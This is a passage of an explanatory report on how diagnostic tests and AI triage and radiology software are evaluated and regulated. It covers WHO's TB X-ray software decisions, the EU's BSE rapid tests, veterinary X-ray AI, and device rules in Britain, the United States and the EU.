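The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) conditionally recommended allowing such software to replace human readers for people aged 15 and over, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The recommendation was based on three products: CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit INSIGHT CXR. *Economic analysis of different throughput scenarios and implementation strategies* names the evaluators as FIND (a non-profit body that assesses diagnostic tests), the International Organization for Migration, the Stop TB Partnership and McGill University.

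New versions and many rival products followed. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that WHO invited all makers in 2024 to submit their software for testing by FIND, and that in June 2025 it approved six products, again only for people aged 15 and over. As of early December 2026, this appears to be WHO's latest decision on these products.

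FIND holds almost 20,000 X-rays from five of WHO's regions. According to *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2024), FIND doesn't share these images with developers and removes their access to the system during an evaluation, so they can't train their software on the test images. However, the published description leaves out how many images came from each site and who the patients were, so outsiders can't judge how well the collection matches their own population.

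A newer study, *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026), tested seven products on X-rays from 3,901 adults in seven countries who had been coughing for at least two weeks. At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. Among 1,000 people without TB, the best product would send 265 for an unnecessary test and the worst would send 691, though the makers of both could advertise 90% sensitivity. Only CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR reached the target of 70% specificity.

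Triage apps are harder to compare this way than products that read X-rays, because different products can read the same X-ray, but patients answer different questions in each app. Researchers could ask patients in a waiting room to use two apps in random order before seeing a clinician, and then judge both apps against the same reference standard. The order has to be random because patients might describe their symptoms better the second time.

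### Setting the threshold locally

Buyers can't copy a threshold from one TB product to another. In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, researchers ran 12 products on X-rays from the same 774 South Africans, 258 of whom had TB. The appropriate thresholds varied notably between products and between versions of the same product. A clinic that installs an update and keeps its old threshold could therefore start missing more cases. Yet Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) write in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* that nobody had independently compared versions of that WHO-recommended product before.

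Since 2021, health services have had a toolkit for choosing their own thresholds, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. In principle, a service can X-ray a sample of local people, test everyone's sputum whatever their score, and choose the threshold that gives an acceptable balance of missed cases and unnecessary tests. If one person in 100 has TB, the service would need to test about 10,000 people to find 100 cases. Even then, an observed sensitivity of 90% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95%.

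Worodria and colleagues found that thresholds tailored to each population reduced the differences between countries and groups, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over, or people who had had TB before. Old TB can leave scars that look like active disease, and moving the threshold only exchanges missed cases for false alarms without helping the software tell the two apart. A triage service whose tool performs poorly for one group may likewise need a different tool or a clinician for that group.

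The reference standard can mislead in TB screening too, because a single sputum sample misses TB that matters. The Covid dispute involved the opposite problem, since PCR detected infections that may no longer have mattered. For *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, researchers followed 483 household contacts of TB patients for a median of 4.6 years. Routine sputum testing found only seven of the 23 people who had TB at the start, and more intensive testing found the rest. More than 30% of the people whom the software flagged but routine sputum testing cleared were later diagnosed with TB. An evaluator who relied on the routine test would have counted them as false alarms, though some may have developed TB only after the X-ray.

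### A test that WHO rejected

In 2011 WHO called on countries to ban commercial blood tests for active TB. More than a million people a year were having these tests, according to the Stop TB Partnership's *WHO warns against the use of inaccurate blood tests for active tuberculosis* (2011). This was WHO's first explicit recommendation against a widely used practice in TB care.

The evidence came from *Commercial Serological Tests for the Diagnosis of Active Pulmonary and Extrapulmonary Tuberculosis* (Steingart, Flores and colleagues, 2011), a review of existing studies. Estimates of sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100%, and estimates of specificity from 59% to 100%. A maker could therefore have advertised 100% sensitivity and cited a real study. Karin Weyer of WHO told the journalist Gozde Zorlu that the tests could misdiagnose up to half of patients. People with false negatives could go untreated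 and infect others, and people with false positives took TB drugs while their real illness continued.

WHO's *Commercial serodiagnostic tests for diagnosis of tuberculosis* (2011) rated the quality of the evidence as very low but still made a strong recommendation against using the tests. The evidence was too weak to prove that every brand was useless, but WHO had found no evidence that the tests improved outcomes for patients, and the many wrong results put patients at risk. It therefore acted before better studies could show how much harm the tests were doing. A health service could apply the same reasoning to a triage tool already in use if studies of its accuracy conflict and none shows a benefit to patients.

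### Who controlled the evidence

| Evaluation | Who ran it | Who held the data | What came out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Covid tests, 2020 | Porton Down and Oxford, for the health department | The chief investigator, who reviews requests for access | Pass marks in advance, findings in November 2020 and a full paper in May 2021 | The government used the Innova test for mass testing |
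| Liverpool pilot, 2020 | The health department designed the study and collected the data; the University of Liverpool analysed them | A local public health data system, with a committee that reviews requests | Preliminary results in late 2020 and a full paper in July 2021 | Mass testing expanded |
| TB X-ray software, 2025 | FIND, for WHO | FIND | A policy statement with FIND's report as an annex | WHO approved six products |
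| TB blood tests, 2011 | Steingart and colleagues and a WHO expert group | No new data, only existing studies | The review and a policy statement | WHO called for a ban |

The makers controlled none of the four evaluations, but the two Covid studies were not fully independent because the department promoting the tests helped run them. Peto's paper is also unclear about the funders' influence. According to one passage, they had a role in the analysis and in the decision to submit the results, but according to another, they had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish. In the Liverpool study, three of the researchers worked for the department, and the national testing service set the sample size without a statistical calculation.

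WHO kept the roles further apart for the TB software. FIND measured performance, and an advisory group judged the results. However, WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025) lists a FIND employee among the group's members, so the separation was incomplete. The document's contents page shows separate results for community screening and health facilities, so buyers can look up the setting that matches theirs.

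The university's scientists in Liverpool were independent enough to publish an unwelcome result, but it had little effect on the rollout. They wrote up their preliminary findings on 25 November 2020, less than three weeks after the pilot began. By the time the full paper appeared the following July, the government had extended the tests to care home visitors, university students and secondary schools.

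## What mass testing of animals shows

European governments had to judge a mass test for cattle two decades before the Liverpool pilot. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brain, and people who eat infected beef can develop a fatal human form. A misfolded protein called a prion causes the disease. It builds up in the brain for an average of about five years before the cow looks ill. By the late 1990s several laboratories had tests that could detect the protein within hours, but only in brain tissue from a dead animal.

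### Four tests out of ten

The European Commission invited laboratories and companies to submit tests that were largely past the research stage and that a manufacturer could produce in quantity (CORDIS, *Evaluation of tests for the diagnosis of transmissible spongiform encephalopathies in bovines*). Moynagh and Schimmel, who ran the evaluation for the Commission, report in *Tests for BSE evaluated* (1999) that they accepted four of the ten tests submitted, partly because those four could be scaled up quickly. The results therefore provide no evidence about the other six.

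Each maker received about 1,400 samples. The tests from the Swiss company Prionics, the Irish company Enfer and the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, detected every infected animal. The fourth test, from the British company Wallac, detected 70%, according to *La bataille des tests* in the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2000 amending Decision 98/272/EC on epidemio-surveillance* describes the first three tests' sensitivity and specificity as "excellent" in animals "in the clinical stage of the disease".

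The evaluators also wanted some indication of whether the tests could find infection earlier, when the brain contains less of the protein. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)'s *Scientific Opinion on Analytical sensitivity of approved TSE rapid tests* (2009) describes how they mixed brain tissue from six sick cattle with tissue from 20 healthy ones in increasingly weak dilutions. The table gives the results from the National Academies' *Diagnostics for Transmissible Spongiform Encephalopathies*, an American review.

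| Infected tissue in the sample | Prionics | Enfer | CEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiluted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 1 part in 10 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 part in 32 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 part in 100 | – | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 part in 316 | – | – | 18 of 20 |
| 1 part in 1,000 | – | – | 1 of 20 |

Three tests with 100% sensitivity differed about thirtyfold in the smallest amount of the protein they could detect. The samples from sick cattle did not reveal this difference because they contained so much of the protein. A triage tool could likewise get a perfect score if it were tested only on textbook heart attacks, which are easy to detect.

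A test that is thirty times more sensitive in the laboratory may still be of little extra use on a farm. If the protein in a cow's brain doubled every month (an invented rate), the more sensitive test would find the infection about five months sooner, in a disease that takes five years to develop. In June 2000, French officials chose the Prionics test for a survey of 48,000 high-risk cattle, and many people objected that the CEA test had done better. The head of the French food directorate later replied that sensitivity could not be the only criterion, because speed, supply and staff training also mattered.

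In December 2000 a British minister told Parliament that, as far as the government knew, nobody had submitted any of the BSE tests used in the European Union to a peer-reviewed journal. The minister cited the European Commission's evaluation instead (Hansard, 2000). For a buyer, that evaluation was probably better evidence than a manufacturer's journal article would have been, because the Commission's scientists had supplied the samples.

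### Three months before symptoms

The evaluation included no samples from cattle that were infected but not yet ill. These cattle were the main concern for people buying beef, because visibly sick cows should never reach the slaughter line.

The European Commission's scientific advisers warned about this gap within months. France's food safety agency had argued, in a dispute over British beef exports, that the new tests would soon provide vital information about infection in young cattle. The advisers replied in *Opinion of the Scientific Steering Committee on the scientific grounds* (1999) that nobody had validated the tests for use before symptoms appear. They cautioned against "an unjustified assumption of safety or danger" if the tests gave wrong results.

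Britain then tried the Prionics test on a systematic sample of 4,136 cattle over five years old. It was no more sensitive than examining the brain under a microscope. In May 2000 the agriculture minister Joyce Quin told Parliament that the test could detect infected animals "only three months or less" before symptoms (Hansard, 2000). Her answer didn't include data for that figure, but an experiment on deliberately infected cattle had a similar result. In *Rapid test for the preclinical postmortem diagnosis of BSE*, a rapid test was positive in most animals killed at least 32 months after exposure, and the first symptoms appeared at 35 months.

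Three months is 5% of a five-year incubation period. If infected but healthy-looking cattle were spread evenly over those five years, the test would detect at most one in 20 of them, even if it detected every sick one. If one healthy-looking animal in 10,000 is infected, a negative result lowers the chance of infection only to about 1 in 10,500, so a shopper gains almost nothing from the test. The actual share detected would depend on the ages of the cattle, and would be even lower in a country that slaughters them young.

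In November 2000, three German federal agencies similarly judged BSE rapid tests "little suited" to protecting consumers if used on all slaughtered cattle. BfR's *Authorisation and use of the BSE rapid test* (2000) reports that about 60% of the cattle slaughtered in Germany were under three years old, and that fewer than 0.25% of British BSE cases had been in animals that young. The agencies still expected testing to increase consumers' confidence in beef, which is false reassurance if people believe a negative test means the meat is safe.

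The agencies also mentioned a German study that tested 5,000 slaughtered cattle and found no BSE. By the rule of three, up to 6 animals in 10,000 could still have had an infection the test was able to detect. If the test detected only one infected animal in 20, up to 120 in 10,000 could have been infected.

The tests were much more useful for finding where the disease was. Cattle that die on the farm, or that a vet orders slaughtered in an emergency, are more likely to be in the last stage of BSE, when the tests work well. Switzerland had found most of its hidden cases among these animals, and from January 2001 the Commission required every member state to test a random sample of them. Germany had to test 8,000 a year but decided to test all of its roughly 66,000 dead cattle.

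The Commission's rules required laboratories to follow up any positive or unclear rapid test by examining the brain under a microscope. If that result was negative or unclear, the laboratory had to use another method, different from the rapid test's, which was a sensible protection against repeating the same mistake. But laboratories did not have to recheck negative rapid tests, so the programme could not be used to measure how many infected animals the tests missed, a problem known as verification bias.

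### Field trials and a common set of samples

CORDIS's *Evaluating tests for BSE diagnosis* describes the Commission's second call for tests, which gave priority to those that could detect very small amounts or diagnose live animals before symptoms appeared. This time, the tests had to pass a field trial as well as a laboratory evaluation. According to a Commission notice carried by Times Higher Education (2002), laboratories in different countries would run each new test alongside an authorised one, using samples from routine slaughterhouse testing and others already known to be positive. Times Higher Education (2003) reported that two more tests passed both stages and were approved in 2003.

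A trial like this is good at revealing false alarms in everyday use, because almost all slaughtered cattle are uninfected. It is less good at measuring sensitivity. The National Academies explain that comparison with the three older tests ensured that a new one would be at least as sensitive and specific as those. But if a new test could detect infection a year earlier than the others, samples already known to be positive would not show it. In the routine samples, the new test's extra detections might even have looked like false alarms.

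By 2009 manufacturers had changed several of the approved tests, and different rounds of evaluation had used different samples, so nobody could compare the tests directly. The EU's reference laboratory therefore ran all of them on the same material. For BSE it made three pools of infected brain and diluted each in steps down to one part in 4,096. Each test was run on 216 coded samples while the laboratory's staff watched. EFSA then judged whether each test's detection limit was within a factor of 100 of the most sensitive test's. That was generous, since the thirtyfold gap of 1999 would have been acceptable.

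Nine of the 11 cattle tests met that standard. The other two, both made by Prionics, gave false positives that neither EFSA nor the laboratory could explain. During one visit, one of them, Prionics-Check LIA, did not give a negative result for any uninfected sample. It had passed the Commission's second evaluation a few years earlier. EFSA recommended that the reference laboratory supervise a new assessment of both tests.

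The results were more worrying for scrapie, a related disease of sheep and goats that has a classical and an atypical form. All nine tests for these animals detected the classical form well enough, but four could miss atypical cases that the others would find. EFSA concluded it could not recommend those four for monitoring sheep and goats, although all had EU approval at the time. An average over both forms might have hidden the fault, just as an overall miss rate for emergencies can hide a failure on asthma.

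EFSA wrote that, among the cattle tests without false-positive problems, differences in detection limit alone were not evidence that one test would find more infected animals in the field. It also recommended a similar study of atypical BSE, which scientists had known about since 2004. *EU-approved rapid tests for bovine spongiform encephalopathy detect atypical forms* (2012) reports that the approved tests detect these forms adequately. By then, countries had used rapid tests for about eight years without thoroughly checking whether they detected the newly recognised forms.

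### A clear test for a herd with tuberculosis

BSE tests fail mainly because infection is undetectable for years. The skin test for bovine tuberculosis has a different weakness. It works reasonably well on a single animal, but officials use it to decide whether a whole herd is free of infection.

A vet injects two extracts into the skin of the animal's neck, one from the bacterium that causes bovine tuberculosis and one from a related bacterium found in birds, and measures the swellings three days later. The animal fails the test if its reaction to the bovine extract is sufficiently larger than its reaction to the bird extract. Comparing the two reduces false alarms from harmless relatives of the bovine bacterium. British authorities commonly put the test's specificity at 99.98% and its sensitivity at around 80%, though estimates of sensitivity vary.

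Farmers must send any animal that fails the test to slaughter, so specificity has to be very high. If one animal in 1,000 is infected, a test with these figures finds 0.8 true cases and raises 0.2 false alarms per 1,000 cattle, so about 80% of positive results are right. Inspection after slaughter is a poor reference standard because an early infection may leave no visible disease. Inspectors often find none in animals that failed the test, and the owners may conclude that the test was wrong.

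The 20% of infected animals that the test misses matter more for the herd. If a herd has three infected cattle, the chance of missing all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If it has only one, the chance of missing it is 20%. The test is therefore good at detecting herds with many infected animals but much worse at finding a herd's last infected animal, which can restart the outbreak or carry the infection to another farm.

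Testing the herd again helps, and British herds that have had confirmed infection usually have to pass two tests in a row, at least 60 days apart. If the two results were independent, an infected animal would pass both only 4% of the time. They may not be, because some infected cattle never react to the extracts. Suppose that 10% of infected cattle never react and the test misses 11% of the others, which gives the same overall sensitivity of 80%. An infected animal would then pass both tests about 11% of the time.

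Vets can miss fewer infected cattle by counting a smaller swelling as a positive skin test, or by adding a blood test that detects more infections but also gives more false positives. These stricter rules make sense in a herd where infection is already confirmed, but in a region with almost no tuberculosis they would send many healthy cattle to slaughter.

A triage service that asks a worried user to repeat the questions the next day has a similar problem. If the tool missed an unusual heart attack because it didn't recognise the pattern, it will probably miss it again, and a second all-clear may reassure the user further.

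### Fitness for a stated purpose

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) sets international standards for animal tests, and the Commission's rules of 2000 relied on its manual for confirming BSE. Under WOAH's validation guidance, a developer first states what the test is for, such as confirming disease in a sick animal, estimating how common an infection is, or showing that a herd or country is free of it, and the evidence must then support that use. The guidance divides validation into four stages, followed by continued monitoring. The last column of the table gives a suggested equivalent for a triage tool.

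| Stage | What researchers establish for an animal test | Equivalent for a triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analytical performance | Whether repeated tests of one sample agree, and how little of the target the test can detect | Whether the advice stays the same when the same case is entered again or in other words |
| 2. Diagnostic performance | Sensitivity and specificity in animals like those it is meant for | Sensitivity and specificity in real users, including people told to stay at home |
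| 3. Reproducibility | Whether different laboratories get the same results | Whether the tool works equally well in practices with different settings |
| 4. Implementation | How the test performs in routine use | Outcomes after a limited release |

BSE testing shows why an audit has to start with a test's purpose. The same Prionics kit was suitable for confirming disease in a staggering cow, useful for monitoring cattle that had died on farms, and nearly useless for certifying meat from a healthy two-year-old animal, so a single accuracy figure could not have summarized its value for all three uses.

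EFSA applied this principle to tests for live cattle in 2004. According to Times Higher Education (2004), a test could be approved for protecting consumers, for studying the spread of the disease, or for both. To be approved for protecting consumers, it had to be statistically no worse than the tests already used on dead animals. A health service could likewise approve a triage tool to prioritise a GP's requests without approving it to send people home unseen.

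### Software that reads pet X-rays

Vets can buy AI products that have gone through nothing like this. SignalRAY, made by the Texan company SignalPET, reads X-rays of dogs and cats and labels each possible finding normal or abnormal. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 clinics use it and that it reads about 50,000 X-rays a week.

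Ndiaye and colleagues compared the software with 11 specialist veterinary radiologists on 50 sets of X-rays, 40 from dogs and 10 from cats, chosen at random from a hospital's archive. Each radiologist wrote reports on about half of the sets, and the researchers coded the reports into the software's categories. They concluded that the software "performs almost as well as the best veterinary radiologist".

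That conclusion rests on accuracy, which was 90.2% for the software and 91.0% for the most accurate radiologist. But about 84% of the findings were normal, so a program that called every finding normal would have been about 84% accurate. The next table applies the published sensitivities and specificities to 1,000 findings, 161 of them abnormal.

| | Abnormalities missed | False alarms | Published accuracy |
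|---|---|---|---|
| SignalRAY | 50 | 47 | 90.2% |
| Most accurate radiologist | 36 | 54 | 91.0% |
| Least accurate radiologist | 8 | 169 | 82.2% |
| Calling everything normal | 161 | 0 | 83.9% |

The radiologist who ranked last for accuracy missed the fewest abnormalities. SignalRAY's sensitivity was 68.8%, significantly lower than that of nine of the 11 radiologists. Ndiaye and colleagues acknowledge that the software is better at confirming that something is normal than at detecting abnormalities. A vet who wants to rule out a tumour would care more about that than about the accuracy ranking.

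In a commentary published under the same title, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) dispute the study's design. Their most serious objection is that the software helped set the reference standard it was judged against. The researchers had no biopsies or later diagnoses, so they treated the majority opinion of the radiologists and the software as the truth. Suppose six radiologists split three against three over whether a shadow on the lung is abnormal. The software's vote breaks the tie, so it is marked right whether it calls the shadow normal or abnormal.

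Each radiologist also voted on the X-rays they read, so the same flaw raised everyone's scores and undermines the absolute figures more than the comparison. The software's low sensitivity is probably real, since it appeared even though the software helped decide what counted as abnormal. Its sensitivity was only 53.3% on findings that were not unanimous.

Joslyn and colleagues also object that when a report did not mention something others had noticed, the researchers assumed its author considered it normal. Radiologists often leave out trivial abnormalities on purpose, so the study could count those omissions as misses, which would make the radiologists look worse than they were.

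The study also overstates its evidence by analysing 16,434 judgements as if they were independent, when they came from only 50 sets of X-rays, many of them read by several people. Finding no significant difference between the software and the best radiologist is weak evidence that the two are equally good, as in any trial without a non-inferiority margin. Ndiaye and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that the consensus may sometimes have been wrong, but they defend the consensus on the grounds that it draws on the wisdom of a crowd instead of one expert.

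Another product, Vetology AI, was tested against a better reference standard. *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in veterinary medicine decision-making* (Heinlein, 2026) describes a test on chest X-rays from 56 dogs with lung nodules or masses confirmed by scans or tissue samples, and from 32 dogs with normal X-rays. The software detected 31 of the 56 cases (55%) and correctly cleared 30 of the 32 normal dogs. Its accuracy was 69%, but with the same error rates it would be 92% if only one dog in 20 had a nodule or mass.

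These results may not hold for the products on sale now. Ndiaye and colleagues used SignalRAY in July 2022 and published in February 2025. They expect the software to have improved since, but its maker updates it continuously without version numbers, so a clinic can't tell how much the current software differs from what the study used.

Companies can sell such software in the United States without regulatory approval. The Food and Drug Administration can act against unsafe or mislabelled veterinary devices, but it does not review them before sale as it does many devices for people. Joslyn and colleagues note that products like SignalRAY also fall outside the principles for machine learning in medical devices that American, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2021. Heinlein explains that the laws governing veterinary practice regulate how a licensed vet uses a tool, not the tool itself.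 The vet therefore remains responsible for the diagnosis, but Joslyn and colleagues point out that vets in general practice may lack the radiology training to notice when the software is wrong.

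## What regulators require, and what has been proposed

Software that advises people about their symptoms can fall under medical device law, which requires more of its maker than American law requires of companies selling AI to vets. But medical device law doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company has tested the advice. How much checking a tool gets depends on what its maker says it is for and on its risk class, which some makers assign themselves.

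### Britain

British law sorts medical devices into four classes of rising risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of a Class I device assesses its own product and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). An organisation approved by the MHRA must review the maker's evidence for devices in Class IIa and above.

The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission found many AI products are declared Class I by their own makers, leaving the risks and benefits to patients poorly understood. The Commission thinks some of these products need more than self-registration before release.

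According to HTN, MHRA guidance on software that listens to consultations places products outside medical device law if they only transcribe, summarise or draft letters for a clinician to review. By analogy, a tool in the NHS App that only summarised a patient's answers might not be a device, but one that added an urgency rating probably would be.

The NHS has its own safety standards, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both require a log of hazards, a written safety case and a named clinician responsible for the work. Even a thorough safety case may not include a measurement of how often the tool misses an emergency. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and products are worth using. Its evidence standards for digital products call for stronger studies as the risk rises, but companies can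 sell a product without meeting them.

### The United States

American law excludes some decision-support software from the medical device rules, but only software that advises health professionals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) states in its guidance of 29 January 2026 that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

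However, the FDA also publishes a list of software for which it does not intend to enforce the device rules, because it considers the risk to the public lower. One entry covers software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to consult a professional. Another covers questionnaires that recommend the most suitable type of health care facility, which is essentially triage. Under the FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, makers of such software don't have to submit evidence for review or register the product.

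The latest dated entry on the list is from 2016, and it is unclear whether an open-ended conversation with a language model counts as a questionnaire. The FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't identify which functions are devices or which ones the FDA will leave alone.

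The rules are stricter for some tools that advise clinicians. Software is exempt from device law only if the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice, and the FDA thinks a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to do so. Software that recommends a care pathway for back pain can therefore avoid enforcement if the pain is chronic, but it remains a device if the pain follows an injury. Software that analyses a medical image is also a device, even if the patient took the picture for another reason. An American version of the Sussex tool would probably be a device if it ranked a doctor's queue by urgency or interpreted the patient's photo.

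Under the January guidance, the FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation instead of a list, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that this was not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. The FDA also widened its policy on low-risk wellness products, such as devices that estimate blood pressure. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises makers who want to rely on that policy to avoid features that imply diagnosis or medical management, so a triage tool would struggle to qualify.

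### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A notified body, which does the same job as a British approved body, must review the maker's evidence. Some makers that declared their software Class I under the older rules can keep selling it on that basis until the end of 2028 if they don't change it significantly.

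The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including those used for emergency patient triage. Makers have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. As passed, the Act applied these duties from August 2026 to the uses it lists, including triage, and from August 2027 to AI in devices that a notified body must assess. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A supplier that advertises compliance with the AI Act should therefore say which duties it means and when they start to apply to it.

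| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a patient-facing triage tool a medical device? | Yes, if its maker intends a medical purpose such as diagnosis | Yes, if its maker intends a medical purpose, but the FDA does not enforce the rules for many symptom questionnaires | Yes, if its maker intends a medical purpose |
| Who checks accuracy before release? | The maker in Class I; an approved body reviews the maker's evidence in higher classes | Nobody outside the company if the FDA does not enforce the rules; otherwise usually the FDA | A notified body reviews the maker's evidence, except for some older products |
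| Must the evidence be independent and public? | No | No, though the FDA publishes summaries for devices it clears | No; makers must publish a summary only for implants and Class III devices |
| What must the maker monitor afterwards? | Safety in use, with serious incidents reported to the MHRA | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, if the FDA enforces the rules | Safety and performance in use, with serious incidents reported to national authorities |
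| Who can halt use? | The MHRA; NHS bodies can also stop using a tool | The FDA can order a recall of a dangerous device | National authorities |

A reviewing body mostly reads studies that the maker has chosen and paid for. None of the three systems requires a maker to publish an independent study of real users before millions of people use its triage tool.

Official clearance may also be weak evidence that a device improves patients' health. More than 96% of AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, according to American Hospital Association figures reported by 24x7. This route requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which may not require a trial of patient outcomes.

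In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc in which a language model talks to the patient while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. The spokesperson and the consultancy may define a generative AI device differently. An auditor who hears that a triage tool is "FDA-cleared" should ask which part of it the FDA reviewed.

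### What the maker says it is for

In all three systems, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which regulators infer from the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. A general chatbot can answer questions about chest pain, but its maker can truthfully say that it did not build the product to diagnose anyone. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit. If another company puts the same model in an app and sells it as a symptom checker, that app has a medical purpose.

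A product designed for health questions is a harder case. OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as able to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", according to Ramaswamy and colleagues, which is close to the definition of triage. They argue that health chatbots work as triage tools for their users despite disclaimers that they are not for diagnosis. The user experiments described earlier support this, since participants given a model used it to decide what to do.

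One idea in the FDA's discussion paper is for regulators to judge how strongly an answer directs the user by its substance, whether or not it adds "talk to your doctor." But this would help only once the FDA had decided that a product was a device. Regulating every chatbot that might receive a health question would cover an enormous range of software, including search engines. A narrower rule could cover products that their makers promote for health questions or connect to medical records.

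Intended purpose should be easier to establish for a national service, because a health service that builds a general model into its app to sort patients gives the model a medical purpose, whatever the model's original maker says. The FDA proposes to evaluate the final product as configured for its users, so a supplier could not rely on the underlying model's exam scores.

### False claims in advertising

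Advertising and consumer law can cover claims about products that device regulators leave alone. In February 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced cases against the marketers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole and answered questions, and the app rated their risk of melanoma as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the marketers lacked adequate evidence that the apps could assess this risk accurately. The first settlements barred such claims without reliable scientific evidence, including tests on people. The companies paid $17,963 and $3,930, sums too small to deter a large firm.

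Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Under a settlement in September 2024, the company, which denied wrongdoing, agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures or have an independent auditor assess them. By the rule of three, to support the claim, someone would have had to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe errors.

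In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy for software that detects AI-written text. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general writing. The order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The FTC could use the same reasoning against a triage company that quoted its accuracy on textbook cases as if it applied to the public. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional.

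Officials enforce these laws after a claim has been published. They have to notice the claim, find out what evidence the company holds and show that people could be misled, by which time the tool may have advised millions. The laws also apply mainly to businesses selling things, so they would probably not cover a claim like "the right care, first time" in a health service's own announcement.

### Examining software like a doctor

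The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, contains the most detailed official proposal for testing generative AI, although it says it is neither guidance nor policy. The proposal would rank each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. Innolitics reports that advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high. The FDA's older list treats questionnaires that recommend a type of facility as lower risk. If the FDA adopts the new ranking, it will have to decide whether those questionnaires still belong on the list.

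The FDA would also consider tighter controls on tools for patients, who are less likely than clinicians to notice a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The proposed tests resemble the training of a doctor, who passes exams and then practises under supervision. First, a device would go through benchmarking on large sets of test cases. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, several of which correspond to faults described earlier: failing to recognise an emergency in time, reassuring people too readily, failing to ask follow-up questions, and changing the advice when someone rephrases the case. Reviewers would also count sending everyone to hospital as a harm, so the program that scored 100% under Babylon's definition of safety would fail.

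Clinical confirmation would follow. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the options: retrospective tests on real patients' inputs, running the tool silently alongside normal care, tests with trained actors, review of cases by clinicians, and prospective studies. Riskier functions would need stronger evidence, but the FDA does not say which of these a triage tool would need, and it asks for advice on how many patients such studies should include.

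Passing an exam that would be good enough for a junior doctor is too little for diagnostic software used nationwide, because the software will repeat any fault in every practice. A doctor who misreads severe asthma endangers the patients of one practice, and colleagues with different training may catch the mistake.

The graders, whether people or a language model, would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model. This is better than a company grading its own work, but the evaluation is still not independent if the company chooses the cases and decides which results to publish.

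*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of responses by the time the comment period closed on 19 October. Formal rules could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only several years later.

### Learner plates

The British Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It proposes staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. The MHRA would first allow a new model to operate under close supervision, in organisations able to manage it, and would authorise it more fully once it had proved safe in practice.

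The Commission also wants continuous monitoring, fines for makers that break the rules, and a way for the public to look up safety information and adverse incidents for a particular device. When the recommendations were published, the government said a formal response would follow.

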